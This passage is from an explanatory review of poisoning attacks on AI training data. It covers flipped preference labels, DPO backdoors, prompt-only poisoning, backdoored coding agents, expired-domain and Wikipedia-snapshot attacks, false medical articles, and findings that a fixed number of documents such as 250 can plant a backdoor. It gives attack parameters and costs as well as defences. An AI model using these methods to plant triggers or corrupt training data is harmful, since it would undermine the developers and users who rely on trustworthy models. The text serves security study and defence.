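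*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) covers several variations on this attack. Xu and others altered only the instructions, so a reviewer who checked only the answers would have found nothing wrong. Yan and others trained a model to respond to certain questions as if the attacker had added an instruction to them. In an experiment by Kai Chen and others, 100 to 500 answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant were enough to slant a model's answers, even on subjects the poisoned examples didn't cover, which is close to belief poisoning. But all these attackers could write both the question and the answer in a training example, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do.

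### Flipped preferences

Preference tuning gives an attacker something else to corrupt. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the traditional method, the developer uses thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r. The reward model treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of what people will choose:

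probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The developer then uses reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO, to make the language model produce high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps it close to its earlier self, so that the quantity it learns to maximise is

r(answer) − β × (distance from the original model).

A dishonest rater can push the reward model toward scoring worse answers higher just by marking the worse answer as the better one, without having to craft any text.

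Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFPoison*, made a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters long-winded by flipping 5% of the preference labels used to train it. Longer answers would raise the cost of running the model. Flipping labels at random would have damaged the model's safety training and drawn attention, so they chose pairs in which the flip would reward length while doing little harm to safety. The resulting model was about as safe as before. In a second test, they made it write longer answers only to questions containing a trigger word. To choose pairs this way, an attacker must be able to look through the whole dataset, but a real rater sees only the pairs they are asked to rate.

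In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) sought a more dangerous result, a trigger that would make the model comply with any harmful request. Their attacker, a rater who could also write prompts, added the trigger to harmful prompts and marked the harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, its accuracy at identifying the harmful answer fell from 75% to 44%, which is worse than guessing.

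The language model was much harder to corrupt, because the poison had to survive a second round of training. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments on LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, getting a working backdoor into the final model required poisoning about 4% to 5% of the preference data. In a collection of 42,537 comparisons, that is roughly 1,700 to 2,100. A single rater might produce that many if the developer employed only a few dozen people, but not if it used thousands and limited how much each could contribute. Poisoning the pairs with the largest gap in reward didn't make the attack more efficient.

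Many developers later adopted direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of backdoor with DPO on Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters each. They found that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, could be enough to implant the backdoor.

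That result depended on choosing the right pairs. The researchers first trained a clean model on the whole dataset, then calculated for each pair how much training had raised the probability of the preferred answer compared with the rejected one. They poisoned the pairs with the largest difference, the ones the clean model had learned most firmly. The table gives the results for Llama 2 after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

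| Share of pairs poisoned | Approximate number of pairs | Harmfulness, random pairs | Harmfulness, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 210 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 430 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2,100 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a carefully selected 0.5% of the pairs had about the same effect as poisoning 4% at random. Random poisoning did very little below 4%, roughly the share Rando and Tramèr had needed with the older method. The lower figure for DPO therefore comes mainly from choosing the pairs well, and an attacker who can't do that is unlikely to succeed with 0.5%.

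A black-box attacker would have to choose the pairs using a substitute model, which looks unpromising. When Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the 0.5% of pairs that mattered most to each model, Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of them, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. The researchers also needed the complete dataset to make the calculation and permission to edit it, and someone with that much access could do plenty of other damage.

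Changing the model's behaviour without a trigger was far harder. Even with selected pairs, an attacker had to poison 25% of the data to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. One likely reason is that thousands of the honest pairs teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The model was easier to poison when it was trained for longer or with a smaller β, which lets it move farther from its original version. Methods that detect poisoned images by looking for unusual patterns inside a model didn't separate the poisoned text from the clean text, even when 5% of the data was poisoned.

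These studies used different data, models and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 widely used models the same way, using two types of attack on preference data in eight scenarios. It found a log-linear relationship between the poison rate and the size of the effect, so the effect changed smoothly as poison was added, with no obvious safe level. Some backdoors also responded to triggers that weren't in the poisoned data, which would make it harder for a defender to list every cue to test.

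Fu and colleagues found that larger models were more resistant to poisoning in some model families but not in others. This weakens the earlier warning from Wan and colleagues that vulnerability grows with size, but it gives developers no reason to expect a bigger model to be safe.

### Poisoning with prompts alone

The attackers described so far could edit training examples or ratings. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) considers an ordinary user who can type prompts and read the replies, but doesn't write the model's answers or rate them. This attacker hopes that the company will later train on those prompts.

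The attack relies on errors in the reward model, which scores the language model's answers to users' prompts and gives some toxic answers high scores. If an attacker finds prompts that lead the language model to write such answers, the developer's own training will reinforce them. If those prompts all contain the same name, the language model may learn to be toxic about that name in particular.

Chen and colleagues found the prompts using two stand-ins. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, wrote the answers, and a public classifier of offensive language replaced the reward model. In the simpler version, they ran existing sentences through GPT-2 and kept those whose answers were both toxic and highly rated. In the stronger version, they used gradients to construct prompts that steered GPT-2 towards a toxic, highly rated sentence. They then mixed the prompts into the training data of other models,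 where the trigger was usually a political figure's name.

They summarise the result of poisoning 1% of the prompts as toxicity "up to two times higher" when the trigger is present. The figures for Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, are more complicated. Before the attack, its average toxicity score (higher is more toxic) was 0.079 on prompts without the name and 0.074 on prompts with it.

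| Share of prompts poisoned | Selected prompts: without trigger | Selected prompts: with trigger | Constructed prompts: without trigger | Constructed prompts: with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.139 | 0.217 |

With 1% of constructed prompts, the trigger raised the score from 0.078 to 0.254, an increase of 227%. This is the largest effect in the table, though it used the least poison. Five times as much poison gave an increase of only 36%. The poison alone probably doesn't explain this gap, since adding more should not make it so much less effective. The table gives one figure for each setting and no margin of error, so some of the difference may be due to chance variation between training runs.

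The percentages also exaggerate the differences between runs, because they are calculated relative to the score without the trigger. For selected prompts, the score with the trigger was nearly the same at 20% and 50% poisoning, but the reported increases were 157% and 50%. In eight of the ten runs, the model also became more toxic without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice. All the test prompts were toxic comments from Wikipedia, so the scores don't show how the model would answer a polite question about the politician.

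Chen and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3, by also training a copy on clean prompts. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, training on clean everyday dialogue reduced toxicity on prompts with the trigger from 0.260 to 0.056, but when the training data included constructed prompts, the score was 0.252. The poison cancelled nearly all the benefit of the safety training for prompts containing the trigger name, while toxicity on other prompts was the same as in the clean copy. The attack's strength varied a lot between models. On the smallest, with 125 million parameters, it made almost no difference (0.243 against 0.222).

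This attacker is close to a black-box attacker as defined earlier, but the experiment still makes several assumptions. The most important is that the attacker's prompts reach the training set. Chen and colleagues inserted them at a fixed rate, whereas a real company chooses which chats to use and may filter them first. Based on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT whose training used 4,000 to 20,000 prompts, the researchers estimated that two to ten users could supply 1% of the prompts, which is only 40 in a set of 4,000.

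Today's products have far more users. Suppose a company picks one million prompts at random from a billion. To supply 1% of that sample, an attacker would have to write about 1% of the billion, or ten million prompts. The company could make the attack easier by selecting chats on a subject that few other people write about, but the attacker wouldn't know that it had done so.

The attack also works only if the victim's reward model makes the same mistakes as the attacker's stand-in. The reward models in the tests were small classifiers that scored toxicity or sentiment, and they are probably easier to fool than a system that judges the whole answer. Finally, the victim model has to write the toxic answer during training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model like ChatGPT might refuse many of the prompts, and that attacking a current commercial model could require collecting a great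 deal of data. They ran all their experiments offline on public models.

As a defence, they suggest checking highly rated answers with several different reward models and dropping any answer that one of them flags as harmful, because a prompt that fools one model may not work on the others. Their attacker did not use the rating buttons that most chatbots offer. A later attack, *LLM Hypnosis*, uses both prompts and ratings.

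### Coding agents and tainted downloads in 2026

By late 2026, the main worry about poisoned fine-tuning data had moved from rude or biased answers to coding agents, AI systems that write, edit and run software with little supervision. A backdoor that makes a chatbot produce harmful text can make a coding agent take harmful actions on a developer's computer. Many teams build such agents by fine-tuning someone else's published model on public datasets.

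*Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (12 November 2026), analyses two attacks. An attacker can poison a dataset that others will use for post-training, or publish a poisoned checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. In either case, the resulting agent could run the attacker's commands on the victim's machine.

An outsider needs only an account on a site where people share models and data to publish a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model checkpoint. The hard part is persuading someone to download it. Users of a dataset can find evidence of poisoning because they can read the examples before training on them. With a checkpoint, the attacker has already done the training, and the user gets only the model's weights, which are billions of numbers.

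An attacker who can publish a checkpoint may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described how editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons could give a capable agent a hidden backdoor. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. This is model tampering rather than data poisoning, and it would not work against a company that trains its own models. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could detect the unusual edits, and Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the company hadn't seen anyone using the technique in practice.

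Triggers for coding agents can be hard to find even when the training data is open to inspection. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by a researcher at the security company AISLE, describes models trained to repair faulty code. The models repaired ordinary projects correctly, but when they repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also added a harmless line. The trigger was the project itself, which the models recognised from its file names and coding style, so the training data contained no strange phrase to search for. In 2020, Wallace and colleagues had to calculate their poisoned examples token by token to get the same advantage.

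Agents may also give outsiders a less direct way into post-training data. Developers often train a new agent on records of an older agent's tasks, some of which involve visiting live websites. If a prompt injection on one of those sites misleads the older agent, the record of its mistake can become a training example for the new one. The attacker then needs only a web page that the older agent happens to visit, not a rater's job or a popular dataset.

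## Tainted web sources: expired domains, Wikipedia snapshots and medical misinformation, 2023 to early 2025

An outsider who plants material on the open web usually doesn't know which pages a developer will collect, but Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker wouldn't have to guess for several well-known datasets. Some dataset publishers listed the exact web addresses their users would download, and Wikipedia copied its articles on a public schedule.

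The researchers assumed an attacker who was unskilled, short of money and without inside information. Such an attacker might need to poison only a tiny share of the data. In earlier experiments on image models, poisoning 0.001% to 0.01% of the data had planted backdoors or made a model misread a chosen picture.

### Expired domains

Some AI models learn to connect pictures with words by training on captioned images. The largest collections hold billions of images, which are expensive to store and raise privacy and copyright problems. Many publishers therefore release only a list of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. LAION, the non-profit behind some of the biggest lists, says in *Questions, answered* that it discarded its own copies of the photos after analysing them.

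This arrangement is reliable only if each address keeps leading to the same picture. The curator may have seen a photo of a dog in 2021, but someone who uses the list to download the images in 2023 gets whatever is at that address then, and can't tell from a plain list of addresses whether the picture has changed. Carlini and colleagues call an attack on this weakness split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different content.

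The simplest way to change the content is to buy the website's domain name. Owners rent these names, and when they stop paying, anyone can register the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. The buyer doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, since every later download will include the new pictures. But the buyer can't change the captions or add addresses to the list.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 to see which had expired, then checked which of those were for sale. The table shows five of the datasets.

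| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| PubFig (celebrity faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

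At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M. Older lists tend to contain more dead websites, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some sites had disappeared in the meantime.

This kind of attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. They returned an error message instead of a picture, so they poisoned nothing. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and spent at least half of its requests on that dataset. They still counted more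 than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Carlini called the attack "trivial" in a 2023 talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack, by searching for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In Conceptual Captions 3M they found one match, a domain reseller showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but this check was weaker because about 183 million of its images had changed in some way by August 2022, so they could examine only a sample of the domains by hand.

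Carlini and colleagues used a private copy of LAION-400M to test whether an attacker could influence a model by replacing pictures without changing their captions. They picked 1,000 pictures from domains that were for sale, all with captions containing a word such as "apple", and replaced them with copies of one unrelated photo. For six of the ten photos they tried, a model trained on the altered data tended to label the photo with that word. In a second test, they paired harmless photos with captions that LAION had marked as unsafe, and a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion then classified about nine in ten of those photos as obscene.

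Attacking each target required poisoning only 0.00025% of the dataset, or about 0.005% for all 20. However, each attack changed how the model treated a single photo, and the results come from one training run.

Language models are less exposed to split-view poisoning, because someone who buys a domain after a crawl can't alter the copy already in Common Crawl and would have to wait for the next crawl.

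### Edits timed to a snapshot

Anyone can insert a falsehood into Wikipedia, but volunteer moderators usually remove obvious vandalism within minutes. Developers don't normally collect articles from the live site, because Wikipedia's rules forbid crawling it and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, offers complete copies called snapshots or dumps. A snapshot preserves each article as it was when the software copied it. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a moderator removes it from the site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of attack frontrunning.

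Developers trust Wikipedia largely because its editors correct mistakes. Frontrunning gets a mistake into the data before editors have had time to correct it, but it works only if the attacker can predict when the snapshot software will copy a particular article. In 2022, the software began copying the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Using public records of earlier snapshots, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when an article would be copied.

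They also needed to know how long a bad edit would survive. Making bad edits themselves would have been unethical, so they studied 18 months of past edits and used the editors' comments to identify those that reversed someone else's change. About 32% of these reversals came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

They then combined the two estimates:

share of edits captured = average over all articles of (1 if the edit arrives before the article is copied, otherwise 0) × (probability that nobody has reverted it by then).

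An attacker has to edit early enough to make the snapshot but late enough to give moderators little time to notice. The best timing gave a figure of 6.5%, which is easiest to interpret as a success rate. If an attacker made 1,000 well-timed edits to different articles, about 65 would end up in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues describe the figure as the share of Wikipedia's documents that an attacker could poison, but poisoning that share would take a well-timed edit to every article.

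Some of the assumptions make the estimate too low. The researchers knew only a range of times in which each article had been copied. They counted an edit as too late to be included if it came after the start of that range, but they gave moderators until the end of the range to revert an earlier edit. They also assumed one attempt per article, although an attacker could restore a reverted edit.

Other assumptions favour the attacker. The calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, which Carlini and colleagues acknowledge would probably keep a real attack below 6.5%. They also used hindsight to choose the best timing. They assumed that moderators would take as long to undo an attack as to undo other edits, but a sudden wave of false edits across many articles might bring a faster response. A single plausible error might last much longer or never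 be noticed.

Even an edit captured in a snapshot usually changes only a small part of an article. Wikipedia supplied 1.5% of the Pile, an open collection of text for training language models. If an attacker had altered 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, those articles would have made up about 0.1% of the Pile. The risk was greater for BERT, a 2018 language model that got more than 75% of its training words from Wikipedia.

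Smaller languages may also be more exposed. Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other editions of Wikipedia and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The median success rate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Snapshots of a small Wikipedia finish sooner and run at a steadier pace, so their timing is easier to predict. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia in languages with less text online.

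### Hashes, random order and waiting

A publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by adding a cryptographic hash to each entry in the list. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file changes the code. The user's software calculates the hash of each downloaded picture and discards any picture whose hash doesn't match the one in the list. This catches every substitution as long as the publisher calculated the hashes before the attack.

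Requiring images to match their original hashes also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or compress their images. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. This check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. A perceptual hash, which barely changes when an image is resized, would keep more of them. COYO-700M includes such hashes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match one.

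Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with cryptographic hashes. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. They left it optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Hashes help only if someone checks them. PubFig and another set of face images already had hashes, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them.

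Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack worked only where standard protections were missing and so revealed no new kind of weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those protections. Three more datasets had been released without hashes since they first released their findings. Their measurements support them on the practical point, since hundreds of people were downloading pictures with no reliable way to check them.

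For Wikipedia, they proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't predict when an article would be copied. Moderators took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so they would usually remove a malicious edit before the software copied the article. The researchers calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles. It would require little beyond a slightly longer copying process, but would work less well if the attacker used several accounts to keep restoring the edit.

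Their other suggestion was to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted moderators made in that time. Of the edits that moderators on the English Wikipedia eventually reverted, they reverted about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore leave a fifth as many of these edits in the snapshot. The snapshot would be a day out of date, but this hardly matters to a developer who will spend months training a model. Neither method would stop a false edit that looks reasonable to the moderators.

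Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since changed the snapshot schedule, apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a January decision to stop the mid-month snapshots and introduce a new export system that the engineers considered more stable. The new system draws on a stored table of page histories, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*.

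An attacker now gets one chance a month instead of two, but the announced changes included neither a random order nor a waiting period, and the engineers had no plan to remove the part of the old system that exports the articles. Frontrunning may therefore still be possible, although nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 measurements on the new schedule.

Lists of addresses are also still in use. LAION's *Open by default* describes a newer dataset with 1.3 billion video addresses. These lead to video platforms, whose domains are much less likely to expire than those of small websites, so an attacker would need another way to replace the content.

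Government guidance now covers attacks that researchers had described. NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agencies wrote with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends hashes, digital signatures and records of where data came from. It also suggests buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known poison. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* reports that the guidance warns about split-view poisoning and frontrunning.

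These precautions mostly protect data after collection. Developers can use a hash to check whether a page has changed since the crawl, but not whether it was already poisoned. An attacker may even be able to add text to someone else's page through its public comments. Carlini and colleagues had no equally simple solution for general web crawls, which have no trusted original and no moderators. They suggested that developers might accept an image-caption pair only if it appeared on many websites. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but the rule would probably also remove accurate information that few sites publish.

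### False medical articles

Carlini and colleagues had shown how poisoned material could get into a dataset, but they trained only an image model on it. In January 2025, Daniel Alexander Alber, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and others published a *Nature Medicine* study of what language models learn from false medical text.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a study in which researchers put false medical information directly into a popular training dataset, without first getting it onto the web. They then trained small language models on the altered dataset, and clinicians judged whether the models' output was harmful.

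In one experiment, researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation about vaccines. Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI* reports that this increased harmful content by almost 5%. The attack used 2,000 articles that ChatGPT wrote for $5 in total.

That is a very small amount of poison, but the effect was also small. If a clean model produced 100 harmful passages, a 5% increase would bring the total to about 105. Hackaday's *examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) made the stronger claim that replacing 0.001% of the tokens creates models "likely to produce" medical errors, but the vaccine result shows only that errors became somewhat more common. Even a slight increase could affect many people if millions used the model, and they would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

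According to a later review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, the poisoned models could still do well on common benchmarks, so these tests didn't reveal the damage. Medical benchmarks typically consist of multiple-choice exam questions on a wide range of subjects. A model can answer these correctly and still repeat a false claim when it writes freely about vaccines, especially if few of the questions are about vaccines. Developers could look for such errors by asking open-ended questions about the subjects most likely to attract misinformation, though they would have to guess which subjects those are.

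The researchers proposed checking the model's answers instead of searching its training data for poison. They used a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the established relationships between them, such as which drug treats which disease. Software compares the claims in an answer with the graph and flags any that the graph doesn't support. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* reports that this method could catch about 90% of the harmful content.

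This check works even if nobody knows how the model went wrong, and it should catch ordinary mistakes as well as planted ones. But the false claims stay in the model's weights, so every product built on the model needs the same check. The graph also has to be up to date, or the software will flag correct answers about new treatments. The check is less useful for claims that don't reduce to a simple relationship, such as advice about when a patient should see a doctor.

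### From small models to current systems

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the largest language models of the time would cost less than $1,000. That amount is 200 times the cost of the original experiment and would pay for 400,000 articles at the same price per article. The researchers appear to have assumed that a larger dataset needs proportionally more poison to keep the poison rate at 0.001%.

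The $1,000 covers only writing the articles, which is a small and easy part of a real attack. An outsider would also have to publish hundreds of thousands of them on pages that crawlers visit, and enough would have to survive deduplication and quality filtering. AI-written articles might score well on quality because they are fluent and look like ordinary medical writing. But a large number of similar articles on new websites would be easier to spot than the 2,000 that the researchers hid in a dataset themselves.

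It is also uncertain whether a large model would react the same way to the same poison rate. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (September 2026) describes tests on language models of four sizes, using gibberish and unexpected switches into French as the poison. A model's sensitivity depended on both its size and how far its training had progressed. A result from one small model at the end of a short training run may therefore overstate or understate the danger to a much larger one. Later training can also change the result, as it did when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean examples.

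Testing this properly requires poisoning a full-sized model during pretraining, which few researchers can afford. The developers of Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, ran an experiment of this kind in their own training run. They wrote 50 conversations that teach harmless behaviours and included each one twice in the pretraining data, but left them out of post-training so that researchers could check whether the behaviours survived it (*Apertus*, 2025).

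Many medical chatbots now look up documents before answering, which can help correct errors learned in training but also exposes them to prompt injection. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* calls that risk "often more pressing than data poisoning" for tools already in use. An attacker who can get a current chatbot to read a malicious page has less reason to spend months trying to influence the next model.

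## The number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, 2025

The $1,000 estimate was based on the common assumption that more clean data calls for proportionally more poison. This made large models look fairly safe, because developers train bigger models on more text, and even a tiny share of that text is a huge amount for an attacker to write.

A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text for every parameter (weight). A model with 13 billion parameters would then train on 260 billion tokens. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and others planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. Poisoning the same share of the 13-billion-parameter model's data would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

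Zhang and others had trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so they couldn't tell whether a larger dataset would dilute the poison. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford University, published a direct test. They kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and increased the amount of clean text. For a simple backdoor, the extra clean text made almost no difference.

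### 72 models and one simple backdoor

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

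The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team chose gibberish partly because they could test for it as soon as pretraining ended. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

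They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability of each token given the text before it. If every token had a 1 in 20 chance of coming next, the perplexity would be 20. Each model continued 300 passages with the trigger and without it, and the researchers compared the two results. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by then the text had noticeably broken down.

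The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. In Anthropic's published charts, the 600-million-parameter model finished with an increase of about 240, and the larger ones with roughly 400 to 520. The models wrote normally without the trigger.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so together they contained 420,000. The table shows how small a share of the training data that was.

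| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate by tokens, 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the attack had needed the same share at every size, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

The timing also suggests that the number of documents matters. With 500 poisoned documents spread through the data, the output began to break down about a quarter of the way through training, and with 250 this happened about halfway through for most model sizes. In both cases the models had trained on about 100 to 150 poisoned documents by then, although the smallest model needed more. This may be why 100 documents failed. It also means 250 isn't a precise threshold, since the team tested no number between 100 and 250.

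In the main comparison, larger models were trained on larger datasets. The extra data might have weakened the poison while the larger models learned it more easily, cancelling out the effect. The runs with half and double the usual data help to rule this out. They varied the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model, and the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. However, the team did this only for the two smaller model sizes. Developers now also use far larger datasets than any in the study. The pretraining data for Olmo 3, at up to 5.9 trillion tokens, was more than 20 times the size of the 13-billion-parameter model's.

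### Language switching and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusually crude goal, so Souly and colleagues also tried to make a model switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved at many points in its training. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the share.

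In another test, the researchers started from copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through its original training. All three learned the backdoor from about the same amount of poison. The later copies had already trained on more clean text, but this gave them no extra protection.

The team then turned to fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples they needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula:

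attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. According to this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. If success depended on the share, the second figure would be 3,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so it would be risky to apply this one to much larger datasets.

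They got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They ran most settings for the largest dataset only once because of the cost.

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering the rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The developer chooses the learning rate, and an outsider usually can't find out what it is. So even if the amount of clean data hardly matters, an attacker can't count on the same number of poisoned examples working on every model.

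### Packing the poison together or spreading it out

A training program averages the weight changes computed from a batch of examples, then updates the model's weights once. If 100 poisoned examples are in the same batch, they affect one update, but if they are spread over 100 batches, they affect 100 updates, each to a smaller degree.

Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in some Pythia batches. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. The researchers suggest that a model may have to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour, but they leave this for others to investigate. The tests on saved copies of Pythia fit this idea. Those tests used fully poisoned batches, and the backdoor took hold after only four updates, but each batch held 1,024 passages, so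 the model had seen about 4,000 poisoned ones.

An outsider's documents would normally be spread thinly through the training data. In the training runs of Hu and colleagues, for example, a model processed 100 billion tokens in about 120,000 updates. If someone scattered 250 short documents at random through that data, probably no two would share a batch. These results suggest that such thin spreading doesn't weaken an attack, but they aren't evidence that it strengthens one, because packing poisoned documents together made the attack less effective only when batches contained far more poison than an outsider could expect to place in them.

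The experiments do not show that gradual poisoning works, because each poisoned document was blatant, containing the trigger and hundreds of tokens of nonsense. They also covered single training runs rather than a model that its developer keeps updating.

The order of the data can matter too. In the Llama experiments, poison worked best when the researchers mixed it evenly through the dataset. When they put it all at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but it failed when the learning rate shrank towards the end of training, as it often does in practice.

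The researchers were puzzled that twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor before the clean fine-tuning but not after it. The clean examples seemed to make the model harder to poison later, even though they didn't completely erase an existing backdoor.

In Pythia, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further updates on clean text. How quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had arranged the poison in the training data, but they had only three cases to compare and drew no general rule. An outsider can't choose where a document falls in the training order. For the large models in the study, poison was present throughout pretraining, whereas many developers now follow pretraining with midtraining. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how poison would fare in that stage.

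### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

Clean text almost never contains an invented trigger phrase, so it does little to counteract the poisoned documents, unlike the clean data that limited the attacker in Kloft and Laskov's network monitor. Training on clean text can still weaken a backdoor by changing weights the backdoor uses, which may have happened in Pythia.

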